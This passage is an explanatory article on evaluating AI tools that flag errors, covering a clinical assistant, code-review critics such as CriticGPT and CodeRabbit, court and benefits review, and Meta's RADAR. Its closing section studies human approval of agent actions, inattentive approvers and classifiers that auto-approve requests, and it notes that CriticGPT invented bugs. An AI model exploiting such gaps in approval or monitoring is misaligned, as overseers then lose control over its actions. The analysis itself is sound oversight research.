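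Health workers were also poor at choosing among the model's suggestions. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, and about half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's. Workers followed 37% of those and 34% of the ones that would have moved the plan further away. These percentages are rough because another language model classified the suggestions, but they give little reason to expect workers to filter out bad advice.

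Incomplete notes were part of the problem. The model's advice on tests improved when the researchers replaced the worker's description of the patient with the physician's. Even then, the model gave more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the plan less like the physician's.

### Why better notes have not produced a proven benefit

Treatment failures were rare enough that this alone could explain the trial's inconclusive result. If every failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of treatment errors, as in the 2025 study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Confirming that drop would take roughly 130,000 patients, using the trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. The trial had fewer than 10,000 because its designers planned to detect a drop from 2% to 1%. The true effect could be larger than in this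 example if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, or smaller if many failures are unrelated to the clinician's decisions.

The same arithmetic applies to the patients' own reports in the 2025 study. A 13% reduction would lower the share of patients not feeling better from 4.3% to 3.7%, close to the observed 3.8%. This doesn't show that there was a benefit, but it means the lack of a significant difference isn't evidence against one.

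Errors were very common in the Nigerian study, so rarity cannot explain its result. The on-site physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. The confidence interval for the change in that share runs from a decrease of about 4 percentage points to an increase of 2, so a large improvement is unlikely in that setting, at least by those physicians' standards. The Nigerian tool commented on every plan without colour-coding, so AI Consult might still do better.

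Low uptake probably reduced the benefit at Penda. The reduction in rated errors was larger once coaching had begun, and the later trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. But clinicians in the trial followed at least part of the advice in 77% of the reviewed red alerts, and the Nigerian workers changed more than half of their prescriptions in response to the advice, though this did little good. The trial's control group may also have performed better than usual, because the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended and some of the group may have just spent 11 weeks using the tool.

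There is fairly strong evidence that the ratings partly reflect better documentation. The largest improvement in the 2025 study was in recorded patient history, and the notes grew longer. In the trial, notes were rated higher, but the specific actions it counted did not clearly change. In Nigeria, the reviewers who had only the notes saw a much greater improvement than the physicians who had met the patients. Documentation is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, though, because the 2025 panel also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

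Another possibility is that the tool improves decisions that rarely affect how patients feel two weeks later. The 2025 panel found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet around 96% of the patients who answered the follow-up call felt better. Many illnesses seen in primary care go away whatever the clinician does. Removing a needless antibiotic may do more to limit drug resistance in the community than to help the patient, and treating anaemia or high blood pressure takes longer than 14 days to show results.

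A trial could test whether the tool improves care or only the notes, without enrolling 130,000 people. Penda could randomise its clinicians again and have a physician examine a random sample of patients from both groups before they leave. If these physicians found errors as often as the 2025 panel did, about 2,000 to 3,000 patients would be enough to detect a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%.

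## Assistants that flag problems in documents, code and agents' actions

AI Consult commented on only five fields of a medical record, yet the physicians who rated the visits often disagreed about what was an error. Other language-model assistants read whole court files or computer programs and write a sentence about anything that looks wrong. The general approach used to evaluate imaging tools still works, but a contract has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm an error, and a written comment doesn't give coordinates to match against the error's location. People therefore have to judge what counts as an error and whether a comment has identified it.

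### Finding errors to test against

Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a long document or program. The obvious substitute is the list of problems that human reviewers raised, but that list can be incomplete too. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's reviews of 179 proposed changes to open-source programs with those of human reviewers, who had suggested 447 improvements. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the human suggestions, but about 40% of its additional findings pointed to meaningful problems that the human reviewers had not mentioned. A test that used the human comments as its reference standard would give ChatGPT a sensitivity of 10% and count all of its additional findings as false, including the meaningful ones.

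Evaluators can insert known errors into work believed to be sound and count how many the system flags, which gives an exact denominator for sensitivity. However, the evaluators choose which kinds of error to plant. They may reverse a comparison or change a date, while many real errors come from misunderstanding what a program or contract is supposed to do. The original work may also contain errors, so a flag that doesn't match a planted error is not necessarily a false positive.

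Errors that come to light later are more natural. When a developer fixes a bug after release, or an audit finds a mistake in a closed court case, evaluators can run the system on the original version to see whether it would have flagged the problem. Like interval cancers, these errors are only the ones that somebody eventually noticed, so they may not include, for example, a bug in a rarely used part of a program.

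Two independent searches of the same work can give a rough idea of how many errors are still missing:

total errors ≈ errors found by the person × errors found by the system ÷ errors found by both

Suppose a person finds 12 errors, the system finds 10, and 6 are the same. The two searches found 16 different errors, but the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The system's sensitivity is then about 50%, rather than the 63% calculated from the 16 known errors. The estimated total is usually too low because both searches tend to find the obvious errors, which increases the overlap.

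### Deciding whether a sentence is a hit

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a program that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The program checked only whether a file's path began with those characters, so files in "/safedir2" would also pass. A flag that explains this is clearly a hit. A flag on the same line such as "file handling may be insecure" is in the right place but would not show the developer what to fix.

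In such cases, a judge has to compare the flag with a description of the known error, because a distance rule like the one in LUNA16 won't work. One workable rule is to count a flag as a hit if a developer could tell from the flag alone what to fix. McAleese and colleagues gave their raters a description of the bug and asked them to score, from 1 to 7, whether the review had pointed it out. Raters agreed more on this than on whether a review contained trivial complaints or had missed something serious.

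Mistakes by the judge tend to favour systems that write many comments. Suppose a system really finds 40% of the known errors, and the judge wrongly accepts any unrelated comment as a match 2% of the time. If the system writes 2 comments per change, its measured sensitivity is about 42%. If it writes 10, the judge will wrongly match at least one comment to any given missed error about 18% of the time, and measured sensitivity rises to 51%.

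Many studies now use a language model as the judge because people can't read tens of thousands of comments, but some models agree with people much less than others. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, 2026) had three models sort review comments into 15 categories and compared the results with labels that two researchers had agreed on for 100 comments. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.74 for one model, 0.70 for another and 0.38 for the third. Sorting comments is a different task from matching them to errors, but the range is wide enough that evaluators should compare any automated judge with human judgments before using it.

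A flag can also be true but not worth reading, such as a remark that a variable could have a clearer name. Counting these flags as correct lets a system improve its score by writing more of them, but counting them as false makes a system that raises minor but useful points look as if it invents problems. Reporting trivial flags separately lets readers apply their own standard.

### A worked example

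Suppose evaluators test a code-review tool on 20 changes with 10 known errors, of which they planted 6 and learned of 4 from later fixes. They run the tool twice, first telling it to report only serious problems and then telling it to report everything. A judge sorts the comments:

| | Serious problems only | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that match a known error | 5 | 8 |
| Comments on real errors nobody had listed | 1 | 3 |
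| True but trivial comments | 4 | 25 |
| False comments | 10 | 24 |
| Known errors found | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False flags per change | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| False or trivial flags per change | 0.7 | 2.45 |

At the second setting, two comments describe the same known error, so the 8 matching comments cover 7 errors. The two settings give two points on an FROC curve, at 50% and 70% of errors found. The second setting finds two more known errors but also produces 14 more false comments and 21 more trivial ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a developer takes to dismiss a trivial comment, which the evaluators would have to measure.

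Adding the three unlisted errors to the list could only make the tool look better, as in the recheck of LUNA16's false positives. The evaluators should leave these errors out of the tool's score, but should not count the tool's comments about them as false.

Changes also differ much more in length than mammograms do. Suppose the 20 changes contain 4,000 lines of code, half of them in one very large change, which received 12 of the 24 false comments. The average is 1.2 false comments per change, but the developer of the large change received 12 and the other 19 developers averaged about 0.6. The large change and the rest both had 6 false comments per 1,000 lines. The rate per line is better for comparing tools, and the rate per change shows how much work each reviewer gets.

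The table below pairs the main imaging measures with their nearest counterparts.

| In imaging | Nearest counterpart for written flags | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of planted or later-discovered errors that the system flags | Planted errors may be unlike real ones, and later lists omit errors nobody noticed |
| Specificity | Share of apparently sound documents that receive no flag | Nobody can be sure that a long document is free of errors |
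| False positives per case | False flags per document and per 1,000 lines or words, with trivial flags separate | People disagree about what is trivial |
| Rule for how close a mark must be | A judge's decision that a flag describes the known error | Vague or numerous flags can match by luck |
| FROC curve | Errors found against false flags at several instructions or output lengths | A new instruction can change which errors the system looks for |
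| Positive predictive value | Share of flags that an independent expert confirms | Studies often substitute the share that users accept |
| Reader study | People review the same documents or changes with and without flags | Each review can take an hour, so samples are small |
| Interval cancers | Reverted changes, repairs and failures after release | These also depend on how risky the work was |

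### Debt cases in Los Angeles

These assistants work best when reviewers have a fixed list of things to check. In American debt collection cases, for example, if the person sued does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment in favor of the company that sued. Staff at the Los Angeles Superior Court review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant passages from the case file.

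The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. They compared 204 reviews from each group, paired by case. The reference standard was the majority view of three trained research assistants. Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant (P = 0.0001). The abstract's figure of 6.0% is the same gain divided by the unaided accuracy. Students with the assistant also spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement, or about a minute and a half less per case.

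Five of the requirements had at least one defect. In the table below, precision is the share of the students' rejections that were correct, and recall is the share of defects they rejected.

| Requirement | Defects | Precision alone, assisted | Recall alone, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 41%, 57% | 91%, 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 34%, 57% | 68%, 63% |
| Request consistent with original complaint | 18 | 46%, 49% | 61%, 94% |
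| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 30%, 57% | 79%, 86% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 12%, 21% | 50%, 50% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. Converted to counts, these percentages mean that the unaided students caught about 67 of the 89 defects and wrongly rejected about 128 valid items, while the assisted students caught about 75 and wrongly rejected about 70. Six of the eight extra defects concerned whether the request was consistent with the complaint. Worledge and colleagues describe the change in recall on that requirement as a matter of one or two cases, but a rise from 61% to 94% of 18 defects is a rise from 11 to 17.

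The court has the opposite problem of granting judgment in defective cases. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which it had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, while 10% had defects that should have reduced the award. Among 92 cases sampled from the requests, six had defects of the most serious kind, and the court had rejected none of them. An assistant that mainly stops reviewers from rejecting valid cases would help little in a court that rejects almost nothing. The rise in recall is more relevant, but it is based on few defects.

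The two groups also consisted of different people. At 12 cases each, 204 reviews came from 17 students, so a few unusually careful students in one group could account for part of the difference. Some of the gain may also come from speed. Each case had a 10-minute limit, after which the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slower students could miss defects they had no time to look for. A study of judgement should report how often students reached the limit, even though courts also work under time pressure.

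The researchers could calculate precision and recall because the assistant checked the file against a fixed list of requirements. If it had looked for anything wrong with the file, they would have needed planted errors or a judge to match its comments to known errors.

### When a flag replaces the ordinary check

In the court study, people using the assistant still had to decide every requirement. An understaffed agency may instead have its staff check only what the system flags. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this choice for SNAP, the American programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before paying benefits.

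The simulation used real records of past payment errors, but its figures for the AI and the reviewers are assumptions:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that the documents could reveal, and 80% of its flags are real.
- Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and the reviewer corrects a real error 80% of the time.
- An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as income from work, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.
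- The AI cannot flag something that leaves no trace in the documents, such as a job the applicant never mentioned.

In the main version, staff check all the flags, starting with the cases that a statistical model rates as riskiest, and then search the cases without flags. They never search the unflagged parts of flagged cases. Of the 27 states and other jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, 26 fell below it. In another version, staff also make ordinary checks of those unflagged parts, and all 27 fell below 6%.

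For example, a clerk has entered a family's rent incorrectly, and the family has not reported a pension. The AI flags the rent. Under the main rule, a reviewer has an 80% chance of correcting the rent but no chance of finding the pension, because the flag has removed the case from the ordinary search. Under the other rule, the reviewer also has a 50% chance of correcting the pension error. A false flag can also cause an error to be missed under the main rule, because it too removes the case from the ordinary search.

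When Chohlas-Wood lowered the share of errors that the AI flags from 80% to 60%, the main version brought 25 jurisdictions below the threshold. When he instead lowered the reviewers' success with real flags to 60%, it brought only 24 below. The second number is lower because an ordinary check can still catch an error in a case with no flags, but nobody returns to a flagged case after a failed correction.

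Only the District of Columbia needed the extra checks to get below 6%, and in most other places they made reaching that target more expensive. The simulation assumes that reviewers search equally well whether or not they have just dealt with a flag. If a flag makes them less careful with the rest of the case, the second rule would find fewer errors than the simulation predicts.

### CriticGPT and early experiments with code

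In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they had trained to write comments on code. The model is now old, but few studies since have used such a wide range of tests.

For one test set, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also tried to make sure that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A second test set contained naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. These were less severe and easier to find, which is unsurprising because people had already found them.

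CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On the natural bugs, raters preferred its reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time. But tests on planted bugs can overstate the performance of a system trained on them. CriticGPT's training data consisted mostly of planted bugs. Before the researchers added a search step to its output, it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs, which a developer testing only on planted bugs would not have noticed.

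The critic also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. When it reviewed the program that should open only files in "/safedir", it found the security flaw but also objected that the program opened files only for reading. To control this, the researchers had the critic write several versions of each review, then used a score to choose one. They could adjust how much the score rewarded length. Longer reviews missed fewer serious problems but contained more false or trivial ones, a trade-off similar to that on an FROC curve.

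The researchers tested how people work with the critic by giving contractors its comments as a draft to edit. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented or trivial problems than the critic's reviews. They were not more complete than the critic's reviews, so people helped mainly by removing bad flags.

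An experiment with a more objective outcome found no clear benefit. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed a set of automated tests, without running the code. Comments from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. Each choice was either right or wrong, so no one had to judge whether a comment matched a bug. The bugs were unusually hard, and the critic could not find them either.

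OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critic's comments, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters working without comments lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic may have selected worse answers, its comments may have affected the ratings, or both. Giving some raters the same flagged answers without the comments would show how much each effect contributed to the gap.

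Another early experiment suggests that a draft can limit what people look for. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they started from scratch or from a ChatGPT review that already reported 42% of them on average. The second group added very little to the draft. If they had kept everything correct in it and found half of the remaining problems, they would have reached about 71%, though that figure is probably too high because it assumes that people and ChatGPT miss unrelated problems.

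### How developers respond to AI code review

Millions of AI comments on real projects are now public, but most projects record only what developers did with them. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. They examined 31,073 of its comments that had received a reply and used GPT-5.1 to classify the replies, after checking it against 297 that people had labelled:

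| Developer's response | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 11,297 | 36.4% |
| Asked colleagues about it | 2,276 | 7.3% |
| Rejected as an intended compromise or a matter of taste | 7,345 | 23.6% |
| Rejected as redundant or outside the change's purpose | 2,585 | 8.3% |
| Rejected as false | 7,570 | 24.4% |

Developers accepted 36% of the comments and called 24% false. The share of correct comments is therefore 36% if only accepted comments count as correct, and up to 76% if every comment not called false counts. Neither share is a positive predictive value, because nobody independently checked the developers' replies.

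This is harder when the reviewer has a stake in the answer. A radiologist has none in whether a scan looks normal, but the person who answers a code comment often wrote the code. Authors know things that outsiders don't. One developer in the study reasonably rejected a request for error handling because the code was only a prototype. But authors may also defend a mistake or miss it again. Evaluators could have the author and an independent developer judge the same random sample of comments, then examine their disagreements.

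Lin and colleagues also excluded the 91% of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments on changes in these projects that received no reply. Some developers will have fixed the problem without answering, and others will have ignored the comment, so acceptance across all the comments could be higher or lower than 36%.

Other studies count a comment as successful when somebody marks the discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues examined about 54,700 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex, of which about 71% were resolved and 15,652 were not. According to *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026), the appliance maker Beko reported 73.8% for its own AI reviewer. These rates are about twice the acceptance rate for CodeRabbit, but the difference may come largely from what the studies counted, because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved after rejecting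 the comment.

### Why acceptance is not correctness

An acceptance rate, like an override rate, depends on the users as well as the flags. Suppose 60% of one tool's comments are correct, and developers accept 70% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Only 40% of a second tool's comments are correct, but its users accept 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Both tools have a 50% acceptance rate.

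Convenience also affects the acceptance rate. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it came with replacement code. A developer can accept such a comment with little effort, perhaps without deciding whether the original code was wrong. Reviewers may also remove poor comments before the code's author sees them. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of those who described using AI for review said they generated comments and posted only some of them. A high acceptance rate on the posted comments reflects the reviewer's selection as well as the tool's accuracy.

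Even an accepted comment may not lead to a repair. Alenezi gives the example of a program that accepts an order for −3 items, although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. After a reviewer comments on this, the developer first reformats the line, then makes the program reject negative numbers but not zero, and finally fixes the problem. Later, a change to another part of the program lets zero through again. A tool that treats any change to the line as a repair would report success after the reformatting and would not detect the error when it returned.

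Alenezi tested this rule on 441 problems in constructed histories of small programs. When a problem was still present, the rule wrongly classified it as resolved 72.9% of the time. The rate may be very different in real projects, because Alenezi built the histories to include partial repairs and returning errors. Running a test for the specific problem after each relevant change would be a better measure. The test has to cover the whole problem. For example, if a program should reject both −3 and zero, a test that tries only −3 would pass even if the program still accepted zero.

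Like the experts' ratings of AI Consult's red alerts, acceptance also says nothing about the errors that a tool missed.

### Counting defects after release

Later defects are closer to what a company cares about, but they can be just as misleading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied an employer that required staff to double their output, and counted how often developers had to repair their code soon after it was merged into the main program. The study covers code written with AI rather than AI review, but its method would work for either. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix within seven days of a change labelled as AI-written than of other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, which defects should not cause. The study estimated the difference between the two effects at only 0.3 points, which could easily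 be chance, so the extra bug fixes apparently came from developers being busier and are not good evidence of worse code.

Without the comparison with new features, the researchers would probably have blamed the AI. An evaluation of AI review could make the same comparison, although a later fix is only weakly linked to a change when nobody knows whether the fix touched the same code.

Selection is a bigger problem in Meta's results. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which approves some code changes without a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and released more than 331,000. The changes it released were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in live services) one-fiftieth as often.

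However, RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe. It uses a model to predict which changes will cause incidents, and Adams and colleagues describe an example setting that flags 10% of all changes and 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, the flagged changes would have 6 times the average incident rate and the rest 0.44 times, a 14-fold difference before any review. RADAR also applies other restrictions, so selection could explain much or all of the gap. Meta could measure the effect of review by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the incident rates of the two halves.

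The time saved by AI review is also uncertain. In the developer survey, people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of code they had to review than those who did not. AI comments may add work, but developers with too much to review may also be the most likely to try AI.

### Agents that ask before acting

Some AI agents ask a person for approval before actions such as deleting a file or running a command. These requests work like flags, but the agent flags every action of a certain kind, whether or not it is safe. Approval rates are therefore likely to be high even if people read every request carefully.

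Meta has published figures for RACER, a coding agent that submits its work for human approval. RACER was releasing about 3,000 changes a week when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, and 59% went through without human revisions. That may mean the agent's work was good, or that reviewers approved it without looking closely.

Invented figures for 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, show why the approval rate can't distinguish these explanations:

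| | Careful user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Safe requests approved | 970 of 990 | 960 of 990 |
| Harmful requests approved | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Approval rate | 97.1% | 97.0% |

The careful user stops nine harmful actions and the inattentive user stops none, but their approval rates are almost identical because nearly all the requests are safe.

A developer could distinguish careful users from inattentive ones by planting requests, much as a hospital could mix old exams in with new ones. The developer would occasionally insert a request for a harmful action, such as deleting a folder unrelated to the task, and the software would block the action whatever the user answered. The developer would also insert safe requests that look similar and are equally long. A careful user would reject many more of the harmful requests than of the safe ones, while an inattentive user would reject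 both about equally often. If a user rejected 80% of 20 harmful requests, the standard error would be 9 percentage points, so even one person's result would be informative. However, planted requests test only whether users recognise the kinds of harm that the developer thought of.

Response times are weaker evidence. Someone who approves a long, unfamiliar command in half a second probably hasn't read it, but people don't need to reread a safe command they have seen a hundred times.

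Developers can also use a classifier, a program that sorts requests by risk, to approve the safest ones automatically. RADAR does this for code changes. After Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, RADAR approved about 60% of the changes it reviewed. Nobody sees the harmful requests that such a classifier wrongly labels as safe.

Suppose a classifier automatically approves 900 of the 990 safe requests in the example and 2 of the 10 harmful ones. The user then sees 98 requests instead of 1,000. If the careful user's habits stay the same, about three harmful actions go ahead instead of one, because two never reach her. If the inattentive user still approves every harmful request he sees, all 10 go ahead. If the shorter list leads him to read the requests and catch half of the eight harmful ones, only six do. The number of prompts removed is the same for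 both users, so it doesn't show that the classifier makes the careful user's results worse and may improve the inattentive user's.

The approval rate is more informative after such a change, because harmful requests make up about 8% of what the user sees. The careful user's rate should fall from 97% to about 91%, while the inattentive user's rate stays at 97%. The approval rate is still only a clue, since the remaining safe requests may also be harder to judge. Planting requests before and after the change would test directly whether people had become more attentive, as long as some of them go through the classifier first to measure how many it lets past.
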